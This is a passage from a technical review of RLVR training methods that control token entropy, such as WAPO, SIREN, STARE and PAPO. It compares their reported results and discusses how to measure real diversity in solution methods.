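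The second row matters most for a medium-probability bonus, because rewarding less likely tokens in right answers is close to the original proposal. Training on these tokens alone made the model collapse. But A3PO doubled their reward while still training on all the others, and accuracy improved. The runs on single token types therefore show the direction of each type's effect, but not how much of it can be added without harming the model.

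Combining two types gave more useful results. SmolLM3-3B collapsed quickly when trained on peaks alone, even though these included the one stable type. It learned quickly when trained on wrong answers alone and collapsed later. It was more stable when trained on valleys alone but scored lower than with ordinary training. It did about as well when trained on right answers alone as with DAPO.

### Learning only from the winners

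Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), the method the paper derives from these runs, replaces each advantage A with the larger of A and zero. If two of eight answers are right, they keep their advantage of +1.73, and the six wrong answers get 0 instead of −0.58. A group with no right answers contributes nothing.

WAPO also gives more weight to hard prompts. Let q be the chance that the policy answers a prompt correctly. If the reward is 1 or 0 and training doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, the expected WAPO update is (1 − q) times the gradient of q. The multiplier is 0.9 for a prompt the model solves 10% of the time and 0.1 for one it solves 90% of the time. Averaging over only the successful answers would make the multiplier (1 − q)/q, which is 9 and 0.11 for the same two prompts. The paper rejects this version because it could give too much weight to rare successes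 that were partly luck.

The table compares WAPO with the best of three baselines: GRPO, DAPO and GSPO (a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens). OTT-QA and HotpotQA are question-answering tasks that require the model to search for information several times.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTT-QA | 27.6% → 37.4% | 32.6% → 29.6% | 10.5% → 13.7% |
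| HotpotQA | 41.3% → 45.8% | 42.4% → 43.6% | 24.4% → 34.9% |
| MATH-500 | 79.5% → 78.9% | 75.9% → 74.9% | 67.2% → 66.9% |
| NuminaMath-LEAN | 65.2% → 62.0% | 58.8% → 57.6% | 44.3% → 42.8% |

WAPO did better in five of the six comparisons on search tasks, where DAPO collapsed in four of its six runs. It did worse in all six in mathematics, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. Jin and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their run without penalties ended with almost no entropy and lower accuracy than GRPO. Dropping penalties removes one source of rising entropy, the penalised peaks, so WAPO helps when a high-entropy collapse is likely and slightly reduces accuracy when it isn't.

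### Removing updates by their effect on entropy

A follow-up from the same company, Layer 6 AI, tests the role of entropy more directly. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) picked four combinations of model and task in which DAPO collapsed. They counted a run as collapsed if its reward fell by more than half within 50 gradient steps and stayed that low for at least ten steps.

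In all four pairings of model and dataset, the reward collapsed as entropy rose sharply. This happened at about step 160 for Qwen3-4B on OTT-QA, step 200 for the same model on NuminaMath-LEAN, step 360 for Gemma3-4B on NuminaMath-LEAN, and step 500 or later for Gemma3-4B on MATH-500. The first-order entropy formula, summed over training, tracked the measured entropy up to the collapse, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95.

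A correlation could mean that rising entropy is only a symptom of collapse. YSS and colleagues therefore used the formula to choose which updates to remove. One filter removed updates whose estimated entropy change (leaving out the learning rate) was above 0.1 for Qwen3-4B on OTT-QA and above 0.2 elsewhere. A two-sided filter also removed updates with an estimate below −0.1.

The upper filter kept training stable in all four settings, while the two-sided filter made every run collapse earlier than it did without a filter. With the two-sided filter, Gemma3-4B on MATH-500 collapsed at about step 250. The two-sided filter removes more updates yet does worse, which rules out the explanation that filtering helps by making updates smaller overall.

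Whether the run collapsed also depended on the strength of the filter. For Qwen3-4B on OTT-QA, loosening the upper limit from 0.1 to 0.2 let the run collapse at about step 700, later than without a filter. Two more random seeds on this setting gave the same pattern.

The filter doesn't distinguish good alternatives from bad ones, however. Applying the formula to a few tokens in right answers with an advantage of +1.73 gives these estimates:

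| Reinforced token | Estimated entropy change | Limit of 0.1 | Limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, against a rival at 0.6 | +0.202 | Removed | Removed |
| 0.01, against a rival at 0.99 | +0.156 | Removed | Kept |
| 0.001, against a leader at 0.9 and 99 others at 0.001 | +0.964 | Removed | Removed |

At a limit of 0.2, the filter would just barely remove the reinforcement of the less likely option in a 0.6/0.4 choice, but would keep the reinforcement of a token with probability 0.01. A medium-probability bonus is meant to strengthen options like the one at 0.4. The filter can therefore prevent a high-entropy collapse, but it may do so partly by removing reinforcement from alternatives worth keeping.

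YSS and colleagues also reran the filter that keeps the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. On NuminaMath-LEAN, it kept entropy low and prevented a complete collapse with Qwen3-4B, but with Gemma3-4B it only delayed the rise in entropy.

These experiments used models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, four updates per batch, and clipping limits chosen to cause collapse. They are good evidence about how to stop a high-entropy collapse, but not about how often one would occur with ordinary settings.

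### Why other studies see entropy fall

Most of the papers discussed so far report too little randomness rather than too much. In *STARE*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version of GRPO that discards groups with identical outcomes. Entropy fell almost to zero within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the AIME problems peaked at about the same time, then fluctuated without improving for the remaining 4,000 steps.

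The two failures differ in severity. The model in the run by Luo and colleagues stopped improving but kept what it had learned, whereas the reward in the Layer 6 runs fell by more than half. Low entropy can also ruin a model, as it did in the run that only penalised valleys, but it seems to cause stagnation more often.

Reusing each batch may help explain the difference, but reuse alone doesn't make entropy rise. Luo and colleagues made one update per batch, while YSS and colleagues made four. Jin and colleagues also made four, and their model's entropy still collapsed with the usual clipping limits.

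Clipping is a more likely explanation. The upper clipping limit is usually 1.2 times a token's original probability, but in the Layer 6 runs it was at least nine times. Jin and colleagues ended with far higher entropy after raising the limit only to 1.28. With a limit as loose as Layer 6's, several updates on one batch can keep reinforcing the same rare token. But the Layer 6 runs also used smaller models, different tasks and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, so clipping may not be the only cause.

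The stage of training also matters. Gemma3-4B trained for at least 500 steps on MATH-500 before it collapsed. The entropy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell below 0.2 only after nearly 5,000 steps of GRPO. A test of a few hundred steps could miss either failure.

### How an entropy bonus explodes

A plain entropy bonus can cause a high-entropy collapse even with ordinary clipping. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* reports that a coefficient of 0.001 did little to stop entropy from falling in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while a coefficient of 0.005 made entropy explode by step 40. Any useful coefficient lies between these two values, a fivefold range.

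Only a small fraction of positions had high entropy before training, but nearly every position did after the explosion. The paper suggests that an odd token puts the model in an unfamiliar context, which makes it less certain of the next token and more likely to write another odd one.

Recovery would be hard because, once every rollout in a group is incoherent and fails, the bonus provides the only training signal.

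SIREN, the remedy that the paper proposes, changes the entropy bonus in three ways. At each position, it measures entropy only among the likeliest tokens that together hold a chosen share of the probability. Within each answer, it includes only the positions where this entropy is highest. And instead of pushing the average of these entropies, H̄, as high as possible, it subtracts a penalty for moving away from its value at the start of training, H₀:

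β(H̄ − H₀)².

Because of its slope, this penalty acts like an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 2β(H₀ − H̄). If β is 0.005, the coefficient is +0.004 when entropy is 0.4 nats below its starting value, zero at that value, and −0.004 when entropy is 0.4 nats above it. SIREN therefore pushes entropy back toward its starting value.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct. The baseline is Dr. GRPO, which SIREN builds on.

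| Method | Majority-vote accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 48.7% | 44.2% |
| Plain entropy bonus, coefficient 0.001 | 49.2% | 44.5% |
| SIREN | 54.6% | 46.1% |
| SIREN without the limit on tokens | 49.2% | 43.1% |
| SIREN without the limit on positions | 48.9% | 44.0% |
| SIREN without the starting-value target | 44.3% | 30.6% |
| Starting-value target only | 52.3% | 43.6% |

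The entropy target is the most important part of SIREN. Without it, entropy rose too high even with a coefficient of 0.0001 and the limits on tokens and positions. Choosing better tokens to randomise therefore doesn't make a bonus without a target safe. The target alone gave more than half of SIREN's gain in majority voting but slightly lowered average accuracy.

Entropy may not stay at its target. In the main run, it stayed substantial early in training, rose slightly between steps 50 and 80, and then settled at a lower level that was still above the baselines'. The reward continued to push entropy down, and the penalty only slowed the decline.

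### A band around the forks

*SPINE* (Wu, George and colleagues, 2025) sets both an upper and a lower limit on entropy. It trains models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on test questions without known answers, rewarding rollouts that agree with the majority of the model's own rollouts. Under the standard version of this training, accuracy eventually falls, as it did with the majority-vote reward described earlier.

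SPINE splits the positions in each answer into a low-entropy and a high-entropy group, using the cut-off that best separates the two, and trains only on the high-entropy group. It penalises entropy outside a band. The upper limit is the group's median entropy, and the lower limit is that median minus 1.48 times the positions' median distance from it. For example, if the group has five positions with entropies of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.6, the median is 0.9 and the median distance is 0.3, so the band runs from about 0.46 to 0.9. The positions at 1.2 and 1.6 are penalised for too much entropy, and no position falls below the band.

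Wu and colleagues deliberately made the upper side of the band stricter, because high entropy amplifies the errors in a majority-vote reward. But SPINE recalculates the band from the current policy, so about half of the selected positions are above the upper limit no matter how low entropy falls. If the two penalties have similar coefficients, the band mostly pulls entropy down. It makes entropy more even across forks but doesn't hold it at any particular level.

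SPINE still had higher average accuracy than the standard version, at 45.1% versus 39.6% with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 58.0% versus 52.9% with Qwen3-1.7B. These gains combine the effects of the band and the choice of positions.

### Turning the adjustment on and off

In ordinary RLVR, the effects of different draws on entropy nearly cancel, so very small changes can reverse its direction. Luo and colleagues tested this by multiplying the advantages of the least likely 10% of tokens in correct answers by a constant W. With W at 1.01, entropy fell more slowly than under GRPO. At 1.05 and above it rose steadily, and at 2 and above it diverged.

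Their method, STARE, applies this weight, with W set to 1.1, only when the average entropy of a batch is below a target of 0.3. Otherwise it is the same as GRPO. The table shows the effect of this switch on Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 1,000 steps.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.2% | 17.3% |
| Weight always on | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Weight on only below the target | 38.0% | 20.0% |

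Leaving the weight on drove entropy too high and lost nearly half of the possible gain. With the switch, any W from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy near the target, so the exact weight mattered much less.

STARE's advantage grew with longer training. GRPO's best scores during the longer training were 37.1% and 17.7%, while STARE reached 44.2% and 23.8%. STARE also worked with four updates per batch (43.8% and 22.1%). The target still needs tuning, since accuracy on AIME 2024 was 40.4% with a target of 0.1 and 42.8% with 0.4.

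A simpler version gave extra weight to every token with a probability below 0.1 and reached only 38.9% and 19.7%. These lower scores could mean that medium-probability tokens are worth reinforcing, since the least likely 10% of tokens probably include many with probabilities above 0.1. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medium-probability tokens, because the simpler rule also seems to have increased the penalties on rare tokens in wrong answers, which lowers entropy.

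*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* proposes STEER, which reweights tokens by the entropy change their updates are likely to cause, to try to keep entropy steady. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, STEER averaged 49.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, the same as their GRPO baseline, and STARE averaged 54.4%. They took STEER's figures from earlier work instead of running it themselves, so differences in training could explain some of the gap between STEER and STARE.

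STARE can raise entropy but cannot lower it. When entropy is above the target, STARE relies on GRPO to bring it back down, which works when GRPO makes entropy fall. In the Layer 6 settings, ordinary training made entropy explode, so STARE would switch off and the run would probably collapse anyway.

### Responding to the speed of the change

*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* shows that removing every update that raises entropy also causes problems. In one GRPO run, the researchers kept only the updates that the first-order formula predicted would raise entropy. Entropy held up or grew, but the reward suffered. In another, they kept only the updates predicted to lower it. The reward improved early, but then entropy shrank and training became unstable. The upper filter in the Layer 6 study avoided this problem by removing only the updates with large positive estimates.

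The paper's method, PAPO, keeps both kinds of update but changes their relative weight. It multiplies the advantage of each entropy-lowering token by a weight ω and that of each entropy-raising token by 1/ω. PAPO sets ω by comparing how fast entropy is falling now with how fast it fell over the first 20 steps. For a 14-billion-parameter model, ω is 0.98 if entropy is falling as fast as before, 0.99 if it is falling half as fast, and 1.02 if entropy has stopped falling.

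Even with these tiny weights, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.3% with DAPO to 33.6% with PAPO on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 37.3% to 39.0% on Qwen2.5-14B. Changing the range of ω to favour entropy-raising updates made the reward grow more slowly and end lower. When the range favoured entropy-lowering updates, the reward rose quickly at first, but entropy collapsed early and later progress was weaker.

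PAPO can steer a run that is still healthy, but it can't rescue one whose entropy has already exploded or collapsed. If entropy starts to explode, ω still can't go above 1.02. If entropy falls below 30% of its level after the first 20 steps, PAPO switches off permanently.

### Why a fixed coefficient falls short

A medium-probability bonus with a fixed coefficient lacks this feedback. A coefficient large enough to offset falling entropy in one run may be too large in another run or later in the same one.

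The shape −p log p has a little built-in feedback, because it can either spread or sharpen a distribution. But this feedback weakens as the runner-up token becomes rarer, which is when it is needed most. Measuring entropy during training would let trainers increase the coefficient before the runner-up became too rare.

A detached p(1−p) bonus tends to lower entropy, so a controller that used it to stabilize entropy would have to reduce the bonus, or even make it negative, when entropy was low and increase it when entropy was high. If a researcher assumed that the bonus added randomness and built a controller that increased it whenever entropy fell, each increase would push entropy down further and trigger another increase.

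## Do more varied tokens produce more varied answers?

Varied tokens often produce the same answer by the same method. A model's token entropy can also rise while its final answers become more uniform. Higher token entropy is therefore weak evidence that a medium-probability bonus has preserved anything useful, and a fair test has to measure the answers themselves.

### Wording, method and final answer

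Suppose a model answers the question "What is 18 × 25?" three times:

- "Multiply 18 by 100 to get 1,800, then divide by 4. The answer is 450."
- "Since 25 is a quarter of 100, take a quarter of 1,800, which is 450."
- "Multiply 20 by 25 to get 500, then subtract 2 × 25. The answer is 450."

The first two answers use the same method in different words. The third uses another method, although its wording is closer to the first. All three give the same final answer.

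If "Since" (a change of wording) and "20" (a change of method) have the same probability, a bonus based only on probability rewards them equally.

Variety in the final answer is useful only if a problem has several right answers, because otherwise some of the varied answers are wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) gives an example of a problem with several right answers, a graph-colouring puzzle with six valid solutions. Training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO raised its accuracy, but a single solution came to dominate its answers.

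### What total entropy adds together

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* separates the kinds of variety that total entropy combines. It starts from the entropy of the complete answer, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over all the texts it might write for a prompt. If every right answer is also soundly reasoned, this entropy is

H = h(q) + q(M + W) + (1 − q)F.

Here q is the chance of a right answer, and h(q) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right. M is the variety among valid solution methods, W is the average variety within a method, and F is the variety among failures. The full formula also has terms for right answers reached through faulty reasoning, which earn the reward because the program checks only the final result.

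The next table applies the formula to an invented example, in which all the options of each kind are equally likely.

| | Before training | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Valid methods | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ways of writing each method | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Ways of failing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Total entropy | 5.99 nats | 3.09 nats | 7.25 nats |

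In outcome 1, entropy falls by almost half, mostly because the model fails less often, and the model still uses both methods. In outcome 2, entropy rises even though the model no longer uses one of the methods.

Training software usually reports the average entropy per token, which also hides the effect of length. A 1,000-token answer at 0.3 nats per token and a 2,000-token answer at 0.15 both total 300 nats.

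The paper trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms and sorted their valid solutions by method. It converts M into an effective number of methods, e^M, which is 2 for an even split between two methods and 1.38 for a 90/10 split. The trained models kept 83.7% to 99.9% of their starting number, so all lost some variety.

Models that kept more methods tended to have higher pass@64 on MATH500. The rank correlation was 0.81 across six 3B models and 1.00 across five 7B models, but each model came from a single training run. Keeping methods didn't guarantee better single-attempt accuracy. One 3B model kept 99.9% of its methods, but its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 23.05% before training to 22.78% after.

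The models trained with GTPO (a different algorithm from the GTPO of Tan and colleagues) had almost no token entropy left but kept 83.7% and 85.9% of their methods. Whether this shows that models can keep their methods without token entropy depends on how many they started with. If a model began with 1.2 effective methods per problem, a complete collapse to one would still count as keeping 83%.

Failed answers had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 models compared. The difference remained when the paper compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, although it was statistically clear in only 10 of the 12. A medium-probability bonus that ignores correctness would therefore probably give failed answers a larger bonus per token.

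### Less predictable tokens, more uniform answers

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compare token entropy with the entropy of final answers. They sampled 32 responses to each question from models before and after RLVR, then measured how evenly the responses were spread over the different final answers. They averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model after RLVR | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
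|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |

Token entropy rose in ProRL and DAPO-32B, but their final answers became less varied. For ProRL, the fall in answer entropy is like going from 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9. Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B started from the same model, and Skywork ended with lower token entropy but higher answer entropy than AceReason.

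Much of this concentration is welcome, because answer entropy includes wrong and unfinished answers, and accuracy rose in every case. But answer entropy doesn't measure whether the model has lost a method. The three solutions to 18 × 25 would have an answer entropy of zero because they all reach the same answer.

The entropy of ProRL's complete answers probably fell during training, even though their entropy per token rose, because the answers became shorter. Their average length dropped from 10,422 tokens to 6,479. Multiplying average length by average token entropy gives roughly 4,600 nats per response before training and 3,400 after.

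ProRL's training included several measures against entropy collapse, but the model still lost some solutions. With 2,048 or 8,192 attempts per question, the first version of ProRL solved 36 questions that its starting model never solved, and failed on 163 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,400. Chance can make a rarely solved question look like a gain or a loss, but chance alone wouldn't make losses more than four times as common as gains.

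### Forcing variety at the first token

Where a model varies its tokens may matter more than how much it varies them. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) studies the first token of an answer, usually an opener such as "First", "Let" or "To". On grade-school problems from GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most likely opener an average probability of 0.653 and its twentieth most likely about 0.000013.

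Kim and No then forced the model to start with a particular opener and let it continue normally. It answered correctly 87.7% of the time with its most likely opener and 85.4% with its twentieth most likely, and accuracy varied little across the openers in between. GRPO still made the most likely opener even more likely during training.

The opener also affected the rest of the answer. Kim and No removed the first token from each answer and compared the meanings of the remaining texts. Answers that began with the twentieth-ranked opener varied more than normally sampled answers, and those that began with a random choice from the top 20 varied the most.

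Their method, REFT, picks four of the top 20 openers at random for each prompt and divides the rollouts equally among them. The model writes the rest of each answer as usual. They compared REFT with several controls on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using GSM8K.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.53% | 95.38% | 98.64% |
| REFT | 86.28% | 96.13% | 99.39% |
| REFT's sampling at the second token | 85.29% | 95.60% | 98.48% |
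| REFT's sampling at the highest-entropy position among the first 64 | 85.37% | 95.45% | 97.95% |
| GRPO without updates on the first token | 84.61% | 95.75% | 98.64% |

Forcing variety where the model was most uncertain worked less well than forcing it at the first token. Removing the first token from GRPO's updates changed little, so REFT's gain seems to come from learning from the answers that follow unusual first tokens. The pass@64 differences on GSM8K are small because models solve nearly all of its problems within 64 attempts. On four harder benchmarks, REFT raised the average pass@64 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 68.95% to 71.54%.

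A medium-probability bonus would do almost nothing for these openers. With a bonus of p(1−p), the most likely opener would get 0.23 and the twentieth most likely would get 0.000013. Under normal sampling, the twentieth would also appear in only about one of every 10,000 groups of eight rollouts.

A noise filter based on probability would flag an opener this rare, even though an unusual opener commits the model to very little. A wrong minus sign in the middle of a calculation, by contrast, is already an error. Still, openers aren't always interchangeable. In the base version of Gemma4-31B, accuracy declined as the opener became less likely. Kim and No measured differences in meaning but didn't count solution methods, so they don't show how many of the new continuations took a different approach.

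### Rewarding differences between strategies

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, reward variety between strategies more directly. They add a numbered strategy label to the prompt and give each token a bonus of

log(p / average of p over all labels).

With five labels, a token with a probability of 0.4 under every label gets no bonus, while one with 0.4 under the current label and 0.02 under the other four gets a bonus of 1.43. This bonus can distinguish between tokens that have the same probability under the current label. It encourages answers that differ between labels and stay consistent within each one.

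Labels can also make repeated attempts more useful. If one strategy solves a problem 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time, trying each once succeeds 91% of the time, while choosing a strategy at random for each of two attempts succeeds 75% of the time.

On GSM8K, UpSkill raised pass@k by about 3% on average for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it for a 1.5B reasoning model. A model could earn the bonus by using different vocabulary for each label, even if its methods were the same.

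### A more concentrated start can be better

A bonus for variety assumes that reinforcement learning works better when the policy has more alternatives to try. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, tested a related assumption by changing pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. They multiplied the loss for each correct token by

p^(1 − (1−p)^β).

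Setting β to 0 gives ordinary pretraining. At β = −0.25, a token with probability 0.02 gets a weight of 1.02, one at 0.5 gets 1.14 and one at 0.98 gets 1.03. This setting gives medium-probability tokens the most extra weight, yet it made the model's distributions more concentrated. At β = 0.5, the weights for the same probabilities are 0.96, 0.82 and 0.98, and entropy stayed higher.

Each model then went through a second stage of pretraining and 1,000 steps of GRPO on mathematics. The table gives results on six benchmarks for every model except the 20B, whose rows leave out AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 because some of the published figures for those benchmarks duplicate the 10B model's.

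| Model and measure | Lower-entropy start | Ordinary start | Higher-entropy start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, accuracy | 21.3% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| 4B, pass@64 | 50.4% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 10B, accuracy | 16.2% | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| 10B, pass@64 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 49.6% |
| 20B, accuracy | 37.5% | 36.8% | 34.4% |
| 20B, pass@64 | 67.9% | 64.8% | 67.7% |

The lower-entropy start gave better accuracy than the higher-entropy start on the two larger models and made no real difference at 4B. Its pass@64 was only 0.2 to 1.2 points higher, so concentrating the starting distribution didn't reduce coverage, but the evidence that it increased coverage is weak. The higher-entropy start lost its extra variety because entropy collapsed early in reinforcement learning and the answers became much shorter.

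Two other versions of pretraining are closer to the choice between preserving alternatives and removing noise. One penalised tokens outside the model's top 100, while the other rewarded tokens in the top 100 even when they weren't the correct next token. After GRPO, average accuracy on all six benchmarks was:

| Pretraining | 4B | 10B | 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.49% | 14.37% | 34.79% |
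| Penalty for tokens outside the top 100 | 21.25% | 16.50% | 36.02% |
| Reward for alternatives in the top 100 | 21.19% | 14.74% | 34.13% |

Suppressing low-probability tokens helped all three models, while rewarding plausible alternatives helped two and slightly hurt the largest. These experiments changed the model before reinforcement learning, so a bonus during reinforcement learning might still help a model whose probability is already concentrated on a few tokens keep its remaining alternatives.

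### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would train the same starting model on the same data, once with the bonus and once without. Data matter because the same training method can affect diversity differently when the earlier training data differ, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found by comparing 13 Olmo 3 models.

The test should report pass@k at several values of k, including large ones, because the model that leads at small k can fall behind at large k. On a leg-counting task, Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that ProRL solved 28% of questions in one attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. ProRL still led by 30% to 28% at 64 attempts. The two were level at 128, and the starting model led by 40% to 30% at 1,024.

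Pass@k, however, depends only on the chance that each attempt at a problem succeeds, so a model with one method can score as well as a model with three. *EliteReplay* (2026) measures variety with U@k, the expected number of distinct methods among the correct answers in k samples. If a model is always right and divides its answers 90/10 between two methods, its U@8 is 1.57. With an even split, its U@8 is 1.99, and pass@8 is 100% in both cases.

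Measuring the variety of answers requires deciding what counts as a different method. *DyJR* (2026) used a language model to group 16 solutions to each of 50 problems, merging those that differed only in wording or order of calculation. Its training method kept more strategies than GRPO but fewer than the model had before training. The count included coherent but incorrect strategies, so more varied failures could raise it. A fair test of the bonus would count only valid methods and check a sample of the groupings by hand.

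Noise tokens don't affect the reward, so text quality has to be measured separately. Evaluators could mark errors and irrelevant passages in both right and wrong answers. They should sample from the model's full distribution, because removing unlikely tokens at test time can hide a loss of quality.

Two controls would test whether the benefit comes from favoring medium-probability tokens. One would shuffle the bonuses among the tokens in each answer, leaving the total unchanged. If this worked equally well, the benefit wouldn't come from choosing medium-probability tokens. The other would use a different method, such as an adjustable entropy bonus, to match the entropy of the run with medium-probability bonuses throughout training. Because a detached p(1−p) bonus tends to lower entropy, this control might have to lower it too.

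None of the tests discussed so far includes all of these measurements and controls. The fixed-band runs by Lv and colleagues are closest to the proposal, but they report average accuracy without pass@k and have no random-token control. Lou and colleagues included one, but for a method that acts only on rare tokens. Kim and No report pass@k at three values and test other positions, but they don't count valid methods. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* counts methods but doesn't test a medium-probability bonus.

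The entropy-matched control is the hardest to find. The nearest equivalent is the SIREN run that kept only the entropy target. It achieved much of SIREN's gain in majority voting, so researchers could easily credit a bonus with an improvement that came from controlling entropy.
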